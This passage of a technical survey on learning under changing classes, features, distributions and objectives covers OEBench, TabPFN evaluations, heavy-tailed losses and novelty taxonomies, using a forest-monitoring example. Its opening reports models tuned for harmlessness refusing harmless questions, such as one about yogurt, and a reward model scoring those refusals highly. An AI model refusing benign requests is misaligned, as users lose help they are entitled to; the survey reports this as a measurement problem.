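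All of these scores depend on the reward models. On one of Lee and colleagues' datasets, models set to favour harmlessness refused even harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, but another reward model penalised them. A higher harmlessness score therefore did not always mean a safer answer.

### Changes of objective that remain little studied

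Zhou wrote in 2022 that researchers had rarely studied varied objectives, and much of the work he could cite came from his own group. Threshold rules and multi-objective optimisation were already well established, but few people had asked how to switch a trained model to a new objective. One likely reason is that researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which require an agreed measure in advance.

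His description no longer fits language models. For example, Karouzos and Aletras compare LambdaMix with 15 alternatives. However, most of this research assumes that developers know the objectives during training and that users can state a weight for each. *MATO* (2026) shifts weight towards neglected objectives while the model is generating an answer, but it starts from the user's stated weights and limits how far it moves from them.

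Lee and colleagues tested a model on an objective that was missing from its training. They trained it on one pair of objectives and tested it on another, with helpfulness in both pairs, humour in one and harmlessness in the other. Changing only the prompt was enough to cover most of the trade-offs, and the range was four to five times that of the original model given the same prompts. But the new objective had a name whose meaning a language model has already learned.

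A monitor that processes only sensor readings cannot interpret an objective stated in words. Its data would not reveal a change in the owner's objective either, whether or not the owner's wishes count as part of the environment. If the owner starts to worry that inspections disturb nesting birds, someone has to tell the team, define a measure of the disturbance, and collect data on it. However, Zhou's original aim included avoiding new data collection.

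## How learners perform on real data where several things change

Most experiments on these methods change one thing and keep the rest fixed, and many of the changes are artificial. In a forest, a storm can disable some sensors, alter the readings of the others and help a new fungus spread in the same week. Diao and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure how common such changes are in real data. Their benchmark, OEBench, contains 55 streams from public collections on subjects such as air quality, electricity, sales and fraud. It covers changes in classes, features and distributions, but not in objectives, which they left for later work because they considered them much more complicated.

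### Estimating changes that nobody recorded

In 40 percent of the streams, more than 5 percent of the instances lacked at least one value. Drift and outliers are harder to measure than missing values because nobody had recorded when the distribution changed or which instances were abnormal. Diao and colleagues therefore divided each stream into windows and averaged the results of several detectors. Five drift detectors compared the inputs in different windows, and four others tracked changes in the errors of a simple model. To find outliers, they used an isolation forest, the detector on which SENCForest builds, and a second method that detects values in the tails of each feature's distribution. An instance counted as an outlier if its score was more than three standard deviations above the average for its window.

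By these estimates, 80 percent of the streams had drift in more than 10 percent of their windows, and 90 percent had more than 2 percent outliers. Diao and colleagues checked the detectors on artificial streams with 50,000 instances in 100 windows, for which they knew the correct answers.

| What the artificial stream contained | True share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 400 outliers | 0.8% of instances | 0.88% |
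| 800 outliers | 1.6% of instances | 1.61% |
| 1,600 outliers | 3.2% of instances | 3.20% |
| 3 changes in the inputs | about 3% of windows | 28.9% |
| 7 changes in the inputs | about 7% of windows | 32.2% |
| 15 changes in the inputs | about 15% of windows | 35.6% |

The outlier estimates were accurate, but these outliers were easy to find because their values were 20 units too high or too low on a scale from 0 to 10. In real data, scores can cross the threshold even when no instance is unusual. For example, if the scores follow an exponential distribution, 1.8 percent of them lie more than three standard deviations above the mean.

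Diao and colleagues took the correct order of the drift estimates as confirmation, but the estimates were far too high. If the 80 percent figure rests on the same kind of average, a stream with only three changes would easily pass the 10 percent mark. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how often real distributions change. The team also removed all dates from the data, so the yearly return of winter could count as drift even though a model given the date could have predicted it.

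OEBench groups outliers with new classes but measures only the outliers. Since an outlier may come from a new class or a typing error, the benchmark does not show how often new classes appear in practice.

### What real changes do to a learner

Including old data in training can make a model's predictions worse. On air-quality records from the Tiantan district of Beijing, a decision tree trained on the first 11 windows of data had a loss of 0.347 on the twelfth. A tree trained only on windows 7 to 11, which followed an apparent drift, had a loss of 0.299, about 14 percent lower.

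A single bad record in another Beijing dataset gave the precipitation as 999,990, when normal values lie between 0 and 100. After training on it, a neural network had a very large or even infinite loss in the following windows. A decision tree's loss tripled, but the tree kept working. Three features in the same dataset were often missing, and a neural network did about as well when they were dropped as when their missing values were filled in. Diao and colleagues suspect that a sensor that often fails to record a value is also unreliable when it does record one.

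To compare learners, they sorted the 55 streams into five groups by their characteristics and took the most typical stream from each. Ten algorithms predicted each window before training on it. The table shows results for five of these algorithms. The first three rows give error rates and the last two give squared errors, so lower is better throughout.

| Stream | Plain neural network | Elastic weight consolidation | iCaRL | Boosted trees | Adaptive random forest |
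|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 0.214 | 0.207 | 0.136 | 0.181 | 0.250 |
| Electricity prices | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.286 | 0.256 | 0.250 |
| Insects | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.294 |
| Air quality | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.182 | 0.498 | not applicable |
| Power consumption | 0.793 | 0.794 | 0.818 | 0.800 | not applicable |

No algorithm was best on every dataset. iCaRL, which stores old examples, greatly reduced errors on the room occupancy data but increased them on the insect data. Elastic weight consolidation ran at roughly half the speed of the plain network, with almost no change in errors. This method is meant to preserve earlier abilities, but the test scored each learner only on the next window of data, where those abilities help only if earlier conditions return.

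Several common remedies were unreliable. Storing more past examples or using a larger ensemble did not consistently help, because both can preserve outdated patterns. Removing the detected outliers improved predictions of air quality but not of room occupancy. ARM-Net and TabNet, which are more elaborate neural networks, did no better overall than a plain one. ARM-Net had lower error than the plain network on all three classification streams, but its loss on air quality was 0.408, compared with the plain network's 0.166. TabNet's loss on air quality was 1.942.

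Diao and colleagues also shuffled two streams to remove the drift. The loss then fell steadily, whereas it had sudden peaks in the original order. This shows that the order of the data matters, but the comparison probably exaggerates the harm from drift. After shuffling, a learner predicting a room's occupancy at 10:05 may already have trained on the nearly identical readings from 10:04 and 10:06.

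A plain decision tree took up about 2 KB of memory, the plain network about 23 KB, and the adaptive random forest between 228 and 2,223 KB. A sensor could hold the tree, but it would need more memory for the window of data used to train it.

### When one repair misleads another

None of the ten algorithms has a method for handling new features or outliers. One could add specialised methods for each kind of change, but most of these methods assume that everything else stays the same.

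PUFE, for example, fills in the readings of failed sensors from patterns in earlier data. Suppose three sensors have always given readings in the proportion 1 : 2 : 3, and a new disease doubles only the third reading. A tree that would give readings of 2, 4 and 6 when healthy should then give 2, 4 and 12 when infected. If the third sensor has failed, PUFE fills in 6, and a detector such as SENCForest receives the readings of a healthy tree. The sensor failure removed the evidence of disease, and filling in the reading also hides that it is missing. A safer system would tell the detector which values are estimates.

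A new class can also distort a correction for label shift. Take the classifier that flags 80 percent of trees with the known disease and 10 percent of healthy ones. Suppose 5 percent of trees now have the known disease, and another 10 percent have a new one that the classifier flags half the time. It then flags 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.085 = 17.5 percent of all trees. The confusion-matrix formula gives an estimate of (0.175 − 0.10)/0.70 ≈ 10.7 percent for the known disease, more than twice the true share.

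New equipment can cause the opposite error. If replacement sensors give slightly higher readings, a detector may flag healthy trees throughout the forest as a new class. Timing could help distinguish a sensor change from a new disease, because new sensors shift the readings for sick and healthy trees on the same day, while a new disease usually starts with a few trees. A method that handles features and classes separately cannot use this clue.

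Most methods designed for joint change handle two kinds of change at once. CoLOR is designed to detect a new class while the frequencies of known instances change, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues addressed features and distributions that change together. Komorniczak's pair of autoencoders handles drift and new classes, but the main evidence for it comes from synthetic streams, which Diao and colleagues found to be a poor guide to real ones. The six popular synthetic streams they examined had no missing values and few outliers. Boosted trees did well on these streams but had no consistent advantage on the real ones.

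### How TabPFN predicts from a table

Another approach is to train one model so broadly in advance that it needs little adjustment for each change. TabPFN, the best-known tabular foundation model, learns from artificial tables that its developers generate from random systems of cause and effect, in which some columns influence others. During training, the network receives some rows of a table with their labels and predicts the labels of the rest. Its weights stay fixed after it has trained on a great many tables.

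To use it in the forest, the team enters all its labelled trees together with the new one. The network compares the rows through attention, which determines how much each row influences another, and gives the class probabilities in a single pass. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), classification ends with attention over the labels of the training rows. In a simplified example with four labelled trees, the network weights them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the new tree. If the first and third are diseased, the new tree's probability of disease is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

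The labelled table thus replaces the training that other models need, which makes some changes easy to handle. The team can add a class by adding labelled rows, drop a failed sensor by deleting its column from the whole table, and delete last summer's rows if they have become misleading. None of this changes the weights, but the team has to keep the labelled data and still needs labels for anything new. TabPFN also cannot predict a class that has no labelled rows.

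### TabPFN under the four changes

A 2025 evaluation compared TabPFN version 2 with six other models under all four of Zhou's changes. The table gives average ranks for five of the seven models, where 1 is best and 7 is worst. CatBoost and XGBoost both use boosted trees.

| Change | TabPFN v2 | CatBoost | XGBoost | Random forest | Plain neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 1.8 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
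| Lost features | 4.06 | 3.89 | 4.89 | 1.78 | 4.00 |
| Changed distributions | 4.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Varied objectives | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 6.75 |
| Average | 3.53 | 3.37 | 3.49 | 3.93 | 5.01 |

The evaluation's average ranks do not support its conclusion that tree-based models, particularly CatBoost and random forests, consistently outperform TabPFN. On average, CatBoost ranks only 0.16 places ahead of TabPFN, and the random forest ranks behind it.

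The test for new classes left out one class at a time and used the model's highest class probability to separate instances of that class from those of known classes. The evaluation reports that TabPFN detected new classes best on all four datasets, but a plain neural network scored higher on two of them, and several scores were close to 0.5, the level of chance. Such low scores are not surprising, because two of the datasets grade red and white wines from 1 to 4, and a wine of a missing middle grade probably resembles those just above and below it.

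A second measure was the share of new instances whose highest predicted probability fell between 0.4 and 0.6, taken as a sign of uncertainty. The random forest had the highest share on three of the four datasets, at 56 to 76 percent, while TabPFN's shares on all four ranged from 14 to 40 percent. This measure can't settle the question either, because a model that was equally uncertain about known instances would score just as well. Also, when three classes remain, a maximally uncertain prediction gives each a probability of one third, which falls outside the range.

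The effect of losing features depended heavily on the task. The next table compares performance with all features to performance after 40 percent of them had changed.

| Task | TabPFN v2 | CatBoost | Plain neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes (accuracy) | 0.852 → 0.725 | 0.869 → 0.764 | 0.805 → 0.743 |
| Several classes (accuracy) | 0.709 → 0.556 | 0.837 → 0.714 | 0.723 → 0.658 |
| Numerical prediction (error) | 0.928 → 1.034 | 0.902 → 1.544 | 0.997 → 1.073 |

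The evaluation describes TabPFN as especially vulnerable to lost features. This fits its results on tasks with several classes, where it ranked last of the seven models at this level of loss and every higher one. In numerical prediction, however, it ranked first or second at every level of loss, and CatBoost's error rose far more than TabPFN's. The random forest's average rank of 1.78 is also hard to reconcile with the detailed results, where it never ranks above fourth after features have changed.

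New features brought no benefit because the test procedure discarded any column missing from the labelled rows. The evaluation attributes this to the network's fixed number of inputs. The more basic obstacle is that no labelled row has a value in the new column, so the table doesn't show how that column relates to the labels. Once foresters have labelled some trees that have the new readings, the model can use the column without retraining.

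The tests of changed distributions used nine datasets, with shifts such as that from California to Puerto Rico in income data. The boosted trees did best, although TabPFN came closer to XGBoost under covariate shift than under concept drift. None of the models received new labels, so a good result under concept drift does not show that a model adapted.

To compare objectives, the evaluation scored the same predictions by accuracy, AUROC, F1 and balanced accuracy. On survey data about diabetes, TabPFN's accuracy was 0.875, within 0.001 of the best model, but its F1 was 0.044, so it must have identified only about 2 percent of the people with diabetes. It still ranked people by risk about as well as any other model, with an AUROC of 0.816 against 0.817 for the best. Lowering the threshold for predicting diabetes would therefore probably correct most of this failure. A new threshold would help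 less on insurance data from New York, where TabPFN had the second-lowest AUROC of the seven models.

### Disagreement about rare classes

The 2025 evaluation recommends TabPFN v2 for small datasets, covariate shift and balanced classes. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2.5 in Open Environments* (2026) recommends v2.5 for covariate shift and imbalanced classes. It reports significant limitations in "data-fitting scenarios" and describes the model as suitable for tasks where its prior assumptions matter more.

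The model may have improved between the two versions, but the choice of measure could also explain part of the difference. On the diabetes data, version 2 looks almost useless for a rare class when judged by F1 and nearly the best when judged by AUROC. A general claim that a model suits imbalanced data therefore means little without the measure and the threshold.

Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*, found that TabPFN is vulnerable to label shift and often overfits to the majority class in the labelled rows. This does not harm accuracy if that class stays as common as before, but it does when a rare disease spreads and the labelled rows still contain mostly healthy trees. Lee's remedy, DistPFN, rescales the predicted probabilities to reduce the influence of the class proportions in those rows. It resembles the correction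 that Saerens and colleagues derived in 2002, so this kind of correction is still needed even with broad pre-training.

### A wider test of pre-trained models

Most benchmarks for tabular data hold out random rows for testing, so the training and test data come from the same distribution. *Beyond IID* (2026) instead chooses each split according to how people would use the model. A bank that investigates past fraud can test on random transactions, but one that wants to block future fraud has to test on later ones. The paper's benchmark, BeyondArena, contains 142 datasets selected from 1,128 candidates. Of the 142, 103 have random splits, 21 use later data for testing, and 18 use groups absent from training, such as a new hospital.

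The paper compares 11 models using Elo ratings, which chess players also use. An untuned XGBoost model has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

| Model | Elo | Training time per 1,000 rows (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network, tuned and combined | 1,283 | 1,317 |
| TabPFN-2.6, untuned | 1,224 | 25 |
| CatBoost, tuned and combined | 1,208 | 426 |
| TabICLv2, another foundation model, untuned | 1,205 | 11 |
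| RealMLP, untuned | 1,056 | 43 |
| XGBoost, untuned | 1,000 | 7 |

On the usual Elo scale, RealMLP's lead of 59 points over TabPFN-2.6 means it would win on about 58 percent of datasets. Without tuning, RealMLP would lose on more than 70 percent. The overall ranking also puts TabPFN-2.6 at a slight disadvantage, because it did not run on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows and the benchmark used the results of an untuned random forest instead.

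Foundation models did worse on datasets with later test data, mostly because more than half of those datasets were large, compared with 8 percent of the rest. *Beyond IID* separates the effect of size from the effect of later testing with a regression on the rank of the best foundation model among 28 entries. A training set of more than 100,000 rows worsened that rank by 8.0 places, and testing on new groups worsened it by 5.9. Testing on later data worsened it by 0.2, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.8 to 3.1.

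Every model could still lose accuracy on later data, since ranks only compare models with each other. The result suggests that foundation models lose no more than tuned conventional models, though with only 21 such datasets, a difference of two or three places in the ranking remains possible. The evidence on new groups is even weaker, because in separate tests on the 18 grouped datasets, only 5 percent of pairwise comparisons between methods were statistically significant.

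Several researchers behind *Beyond IID* also develop TabPFN, TabICLv2 or RealMLP, and some work for Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN. This makes the paper's finding that TabPFN falls behind on large and grouped data more credible.

### How far broad pre-training can go

In September 2026, three months after *Beyond IID* appeared, Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned neural networks still did better on grouped, later and large data, but the new model matched the best of them on grouped and later data when datasets had no more than 100,000 rows.

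Part of this improvement came from a change in the test. BeyondArena normally removes the column that identifies each row's group when labels vary within groups. Prior Labs restored the column, and on grouped datasets, excluding large tables, TabPFN-3.5's rating rose from 1,240 to 1,288, moving it from sixth place to first. The column presumably helps even if the test group is new, because it shows which labelled rows belong together and how much groups differ. Prior Labs argues that the comparison is now fairer, since the tuned models already benefit from practice tests on unseen groups.

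Even with the column, the previous version, TabPFN-3, reached only 1,176. For version 3.5, Prior Labs generated artificial tables in which the test rows come from a different group than the training rows. The network also became about four times as large, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the new tables.

Zhou argued that simulated changes help only if users know, or can estimate, what will change. For these tables, Prior Labs needed to know only that the next hospital would be new, not what it would be like. Pre-training can therefore prepare a model for a kind of change even if nobody foresees the particular change, which seems to go further than Zhou allowed. The same idea might work for new classes if some artificial test rows came from a class missing from the labelled rows and the model could answer "none of these". Success would still depend on how closely the artificial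 classes resembled real new ones.

So far, the protection is uneven. *When to Trust a PFN* describes the accuracy losses of TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2 as ranging from negligible to catastrophic. BeyondArena tests only changes of distribution, so TabPFN-3.5's first place there does not show how well it handles new classes, failed sensors or a new objective, let alone several of these at once.

Someone also has to choose which labelled rows to give the model. When testing on later data, BeyondArena gives every model all the earlier rows, but in the Beijing example a decision tree did better with only the most recent windows. Trying different selections of rows with TabPFN requires no retraining, so a drift detector could be more useful alongside a foundation model than with a model that takes hours to tune.

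A pre-trained model of this size also cannot replace the simple learners on small devices. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, which take up about 440 MB at two bytes each, while the decision trees in OEBench needed about 2 KB. A forest monitor could run TabPFN on a server, but its sensors would have to stay connected to that server, even during the storm.

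## What can be guaranteed, and whether four kinds of change are the right division

A model that works well on ordinary days may still fail during a storm. Zhou therefore proposes judging models by separate standards, requiring excellent performance on usual instances and at least bearable performance on rare ones, including kinds that nobody has observed yet.

### A standard with two regions

Let E₁(h) be the error rate of a model h on usual instances and E₂(h) its error rate on rare ones. Zhou's two conditions are

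P(E₁(h) ≤ ε₁) ≥ 1 − δ₁

P(E₂(h) ≤ ε₂) ≥ 1 − δ₂

with ε₁ ≤ ε₂ ≤ ε, where ε is the highest error rate the user can bear. Each δ is an allowed chance of failure. The total error is

E = E₁(h) + γ·E₂(h)

and the user sets γ according to how much the rare region matters. Suppose ε₁ is 0.02, ε₂ and ε are both 0.10, and γ is 1. If both conditions hold, E is at most 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. Zhou states a looser bound of (1 + γ)·ε, which is 0.20 here, because it uses ε for both regions. He gives no probability that both conditions hold together. At worst the two chances of failure add up, so the probability is at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, or 90 percent if each δ is 5 percent.

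E can rank models differently from an ordinary error rate. If 1 percent of trees are rare cases, a model at both limits is wrong on 0.99·2 + 0.01·10 = 2.08 percent of trees. A model that is wrong on 1 percent of usual trees and 40 percent of rare ones has a lower overall error rate of 1.39 percent. But its E is higher whenever γ is above 1/30, and it exceeds the 0.10 limit for rare trees whatever γ is. This fits Zhou's recommendation to optimise the worst case after reaching a good average.

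The limit on rare cases is harder to check. A model with a true error rate of 10 percent has just under a 5 percent chance of classifying 29 rare trees in a row correctly, so 29 correct answers in a row are reasonable evidence that the limit holds. If 1 percent of trees are rare cases, finding 29 of them would take about 2,900 inspections. The limit can't be checked this way for a disease that has not appeared yet, because no trees have it.

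Zhou wants the limit to hold whatever changes occur. The impossibility results for new classes and changed distributions rule out this guarantee, so the standard is a goal that can be proved only with assumptions about the change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise argues that theory can be used to state, test and exploit assumptions about a distribution shift, but cannot provide an algorithm for every shift.

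### Why an average can miss the largest losses

Zhou's conditions count errors, so missing an infected tree is one error whether the infection stops there or destroys the forest. But he is particularly concerned with distributions in which very rare events cause extremely large losses. For such distributions, if the loss measures damage instead of errors, the average loss on the training data can be badly misleading.

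Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on almost every tree, but on one tree in 10,000 it misses an infestation and has a loss of 100,000. Its true average loss is about 11. A training set of 1,000 trees has a 90 percent chance of containing no such infestation, in which case the average training loss is 1. If the set contains one, the average is about 101. A more cautious model with a loss of 2 on every tree is much better, but choosing the model with the lowest average training loss would reject it nine times out of ten. Estimating the first model's average loss to within 1, with 95 percent confidence, would take almost four million trees.

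In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of values above u falls more slowly than exponentially as u grows. For the Pareto distribution, it is u^(−ρ) for u above 1, and a smaller ρ means a heavier tail. Van Parys and Zwart (2025), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, cite a standard result for such distributions. The probability that the average of n values exceeds the true mean by Δ is approximately

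n · P(value > Δ·n)

So one huge value usually causes the error. With ρ = 1.5 and Δ = 1, the probability is about 3.2 percent for 1,000 values and still 2.2 percent for 2,000. For losses between 0 and 1, the same doubling makes the bound on the probability of an error of 0.05 about 150 times smaller.

*How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) calculates how many observations make an average as reliable as the average of 30 normally distributed values. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3 needs 543. With an exponent of about 1.14, which corresponds to the rule that 20 percent of cases account for 80 percent of the total, it needs over a billion more observations than the normal distribution.

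Zhou overgeneralizes in writing that the central limit theorem does not hold for heavy-tailed distributions, and that training by average loss becomes invalid if inputs and outputs are heavy-tailed. The theorem holds for a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, because its variance is finite, although the average converges slowly. It fails for the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean and for which the average of a million values varies as much as a single value. Averaging still works for error rates, because a loss of 0 or 1 cannot have a heavy tail even if the inputs do. Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi write in *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses* (2014) that essentially all the theory of training by average loss assumes bounded losses or light tails. Heavy tails are therefore mainly a problem for costs and numerical predictions. Heavy-tailed inputs do complicate the theory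 of models with many features, and *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) found no general asymptotic theory for features that take extreme values independently of each other.

### Estimates that resist extreme values

One remedy is to replace the average with a more robust estimate. The median-of-means method divides the data into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. If three blocks contain the losses (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 500), their averages are 2, 2 and 168. The median of these is 2, while the average of all nine losses is 57.3.

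Brownlees and colleagues studied a similar estimate by Olivier Catoni, which dampens large values instead of dividing the data into blocks. They simulated a linear prediction task with five inputs and Pareto-distributed noise, then compared ordinary least squares with a version that minimises Catoni's estimate. The table shows how much higher the excess risk was for least squares than for the Catoni version, as a percentage.

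| Tail exponent | 100 examples | 500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 440.5 | 222.7 | 142.8 |
| 3.01 | 178.0 | 52.5 | 63.5 |
| 4.01 | 44.4 | 15.7 | 15.9 |
| 6.01 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Robust training helped a lot when tails were heavy and did no harm when they were light. *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments* (2016) explains that a few atypical examples can lead ordinary training to the wrong part of the model family.

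But in a forest, the atypical examples may be the ones that matter. If a training set of 1,000 trees contains one infestation with a loss of 100,000, at most one of ten blocks is affected and the median of means is 1, although the true average is 11. This is consistent with the method's guarantee, which allows an error on the order of σ·√(ln(1/δ)/n). With a standard deviation σ of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the allowed error is about 55, leaving out constants. Zhou similarly warns that simple smoothing can suppress rare but important events along with the noise.

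Van Parys and Zwart only guard against estimates that are too optimistic. Their method uses the distribution with the lowest average revenue among all those within a certain distance of the data. They prove that, for large samples, this is the least cautious estimate that keeps the chance of overestimating revenue acceptably small. The revenue must have a known minimum, so the owner must know the largest possible loss. If that loss is 100,000, then 1,000 trees without a disaster are still compatible with a disaster probability of 0.3 percent, and so with an average loss of about 300. An owner who wants to be safe would then choose the cautious model that always loses 2. If the owner can't name a largest loss, data without a disaster set no limit on the average loss.

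### Where the four changes overlap

Three of Zhou's four changes, those in classes, features and data distributions, can all be described as changes in distribution if the lists of classes and features are long enough. Let Y contain every class that could occur and X every possible feature, with a special value for "absent". The arrival of a new class then changes P(y), because the probability of that class rises from zero. A new sensor changes P(x), because it supplies a feature that used to be absent from every instance.

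The case for separating the four kinds of change is that they need different remedies. The correction for label shift, for example, cannot handle a new class, because it divides by the class's share of the training data, which is zero. A new class also requires the model to have another output, and a new feature requires another input. If only the distribution changes, new values for the existing weights may be enough.

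Diao and colleagues make a similar distinction between changing features and missing data. Research on missing values often assumes that the full list of features is known. Filling in values can then compensate for a lost feature, but the model has no input for an unexpected new one.

The distinction is less clear for a language model that receives class names and readings as text, because it can accept a new name or reading without any change to its structure. The division into four kinds of change therefore partly reflects how conventional models are built.

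Diao and colleagues group outliers with new classes, which is harder to defend, because the team should delete a record of 999,990 units of rain but train the model to recognize a new disease. Bing Liu notes on the UIC page that traditional outlier detection searches a given dataset without using labels, while open-world rejection uses a classifier trained on known classes and decides as instances arrive. These differences don't settle whether a flagged reading is an error or a disease. Several similar readings make a disease more likely, but a broken sensor can also repeat its errors, so someone still has to inspect the trees.

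### The same division for unlabelled data

Semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, is one test of whether the division is useful elsewhere. *Robust semi-supervised learning in open environments* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies it to differences between the labelled and unlabelled data. Unlabelled images collected from the web by keyword may show classes that the labelled images lack. Greyscale pictures lack two colour channels, and cartoons follow a different distribution from photographs. Training on such data can produce a worse model than training on the labelled examples alone.

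The remedies differ here too. A program can find greyscale images without any labels and remove them. Finding images of unknown classes is harder because there are too few labelled examples to show what the known classes look like. Cartoons may belong to the right classes, but the model may give them wrong provisional labels and then train on those labels. Three of Zhou's categories therefore carry over well. The fourth, changing objectives, does not appear because the labelled and unlabelled examples serve the same objective.

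How to handle a new class still depends on the purpose. Guo and colleagues mostly treat unlabelled examples of unknown classes as a nuisance, while EULAC needs such examples to learn the new class.

Guo and colleagues' standard resembles Zhou's, but it is relative. Unlabelled data should usually improve the model and never make it worse than one trained on the labelled examples alone. A team can check this more easily than a fixed limit, because it can train the labelled-only model and compare. They also describe measures that track accuracy as the degree of inconsistency, t, rises from 0 to 1. Suppose accuracy is 90 percent at t = 0, 84 percent at t = 0.5 and 72 percent at t = 1, and the labelled-only model reaches 80 percent. The average of 82 percent is higher than that, but the 72 percent at t = 1 fails the standard. In practice nobody knows t, so a team can measure how accuracy changes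 with t only on data in which it has created the inconsistency itself.

### The objective is the user's choice

Classes, features and distributions describe the data, but the objective describes what someone wants from the model. If the penalty for a missed tree doubles, the team can immediately rescore last month's predictions using the stored labels. If the forest has changed, those labels may no longer show how well the model performs.

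A guarantee also applies only to the objective it was stated for. If the owner raises γ from 1 to 5, the limit on E rises from 0.12 to 0.02 + 5·0.10 = 0.52, although neither the model nor the forest has changed.

It is therefore better to treat the objective as a separate dimension, which can change alongside classes, features or data distributions. For example, a benchmark could test how well a model adapts when the objective switches from accuracy to F1 after a new disease has appeared.

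The boundary with concept drift is also unclear. The foresters' decision to count mild damage as disease was an earlier example of concept drift. But nothing in the forest has changed, so the decision could equally be described as a new objective, under which overlooking mild damage counts as an error. The practical response depends on the old records. The team can relabel them if they include the severity of the damage, but needs new inspections if they are marked only "diseased" or "healthy".

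### Changes missing from the list

Zhou's list doesn't classify changes by cause, so it doesn't single out those that the model itself brings about. The monitor with the low threshold, for example, found 40 of the 50 diseased trees among 1,000. If foresters remove those 40, 10 of the remaining 960 trees are diseased, and the model misses all 10. Unless the disease spreads, the model's recall falls from 80 percent to zero, even though neither the model nor its threshold has changed. Researchers call such effects performative prediction. This is still a change of distribution, but most methods for following a distribution assume that the learner does not influence it. Dynamic regret, for example, compares models on the data that arrived, not on the data that a different model would have produced.

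Adversaries also cause changes, and they choose the most harmful ones. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, mention attacks on strong Go programs that use a strategy the programs have little experience of and little time to adapt to. Zhou's assumption that the present resembles the recent past is unsafe when an opponent can exploit it.

Late labels change what the learner finds out rather than the forest, and the four kinds of change do not include them. In the earlier example of a mean that rises by 0.01 per step, a window of 30 readings had an error of 0.054. If each value arrives 100 steps late, the same window has an error of about 1.34. No window length reduces this below about 1.2, because most of the error comes from the delay.

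Systems that act can face another kind of change. *NovGrid* (2022), a test environment for artificial agents, includes changes in when an action is possible and in what it does. In the forest example, a spray might stop killing beetles. This category would be necessary for a robot that sprays, but not for a classifier that only makes predictions. *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects* (2026), which concerns robots, lists changing task conditions and alternative action routines alongside new features and unknown output categories.

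### Other ways to divide an open world

Open-world learning usually classifies the learner's tasks instead of the kinds of change. The tasks are rejecting unknown instances, discovering their classes and learning those classes. This division covers the response to a new class in more detail than Zhou's list, but it gives no guidance on what to do when a sensor fails. Open-world learning has not solved the problem of guarantees either. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* finds that existing methods often rely on rules of thumb and lack formal guarantees of stability, adaptability or safety.

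In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (2024), Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning that adverse events make it better at handling later ones, as infections do for the immune system. This is more demanding than Zhou's standard, which a model could meet without learning anything from such events.

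The most detailed alternative comes from SAIL-ON, a research programme that the US defence agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. It distinguishes eight kinds of novelty, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess.

| Kind of novelty | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | the board has more columns |
| Agents | the opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | the opponent takes longer over each move |
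| Relations | rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | capturing a piece also removes one's own piece |
| Environment | all pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | winning requires capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | captured pieces return after a delay |

This list covers opponents and the effects of actions, but its categories also overlap. For example, a new opening strategy counts as a novelty of agents, but it is also a change in how the opponent acts. "Goals" refers to the objectives of other agents, not to what the user wants from the system. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, defined the eight categories formally but conceded that some practitioners may reasonably disagree with the definitions. Their own main division is between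 changes in how the environment works and changes in the situations it generates, including the starting conditions and the performance criteria. Two of Zhou's categories, distributions and objectives, can therefore fall under the same heading.

Any fixed list may also encourage researchers to prepare for the items on it. Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, argues that partially open worlds risk shifting attention from intelligence to problem-specific skills. SAIL-ON tried to prevent this by hiding the novelties from the ten teams that designed agents. It compared each agent with a baseline that could not adapt. Suppose the baseline wins 80 percent of games before a change and 40 percent afterwards, while the agent wins 60 percent afterwards. The agent's score relative to the baseline's earlier score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Its share of the two later scores is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40)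 = 0.60, where 0.5 would mean no advantage over the baseline.

In the last phase, the agents also had to identify which kind of novelty they had met. Holder and colleagues report that this ability did not significantly improve adaptation, and that good performance after a change did not directly depend on detecting it accurately. This is evidence against building a taxonomy of novelty into the system, at least for games, where an agent can try moves and observe the results. Holder and colleagues consider tasks such as image recognition fundamentally different, because the system cannot experiment and has to request labels. A forest monitor is in the same position. The right predictions after a rise in high readings differ under label shift, covariate shift and concept drift, so the team has to identify the kind of change before it can correct the model.
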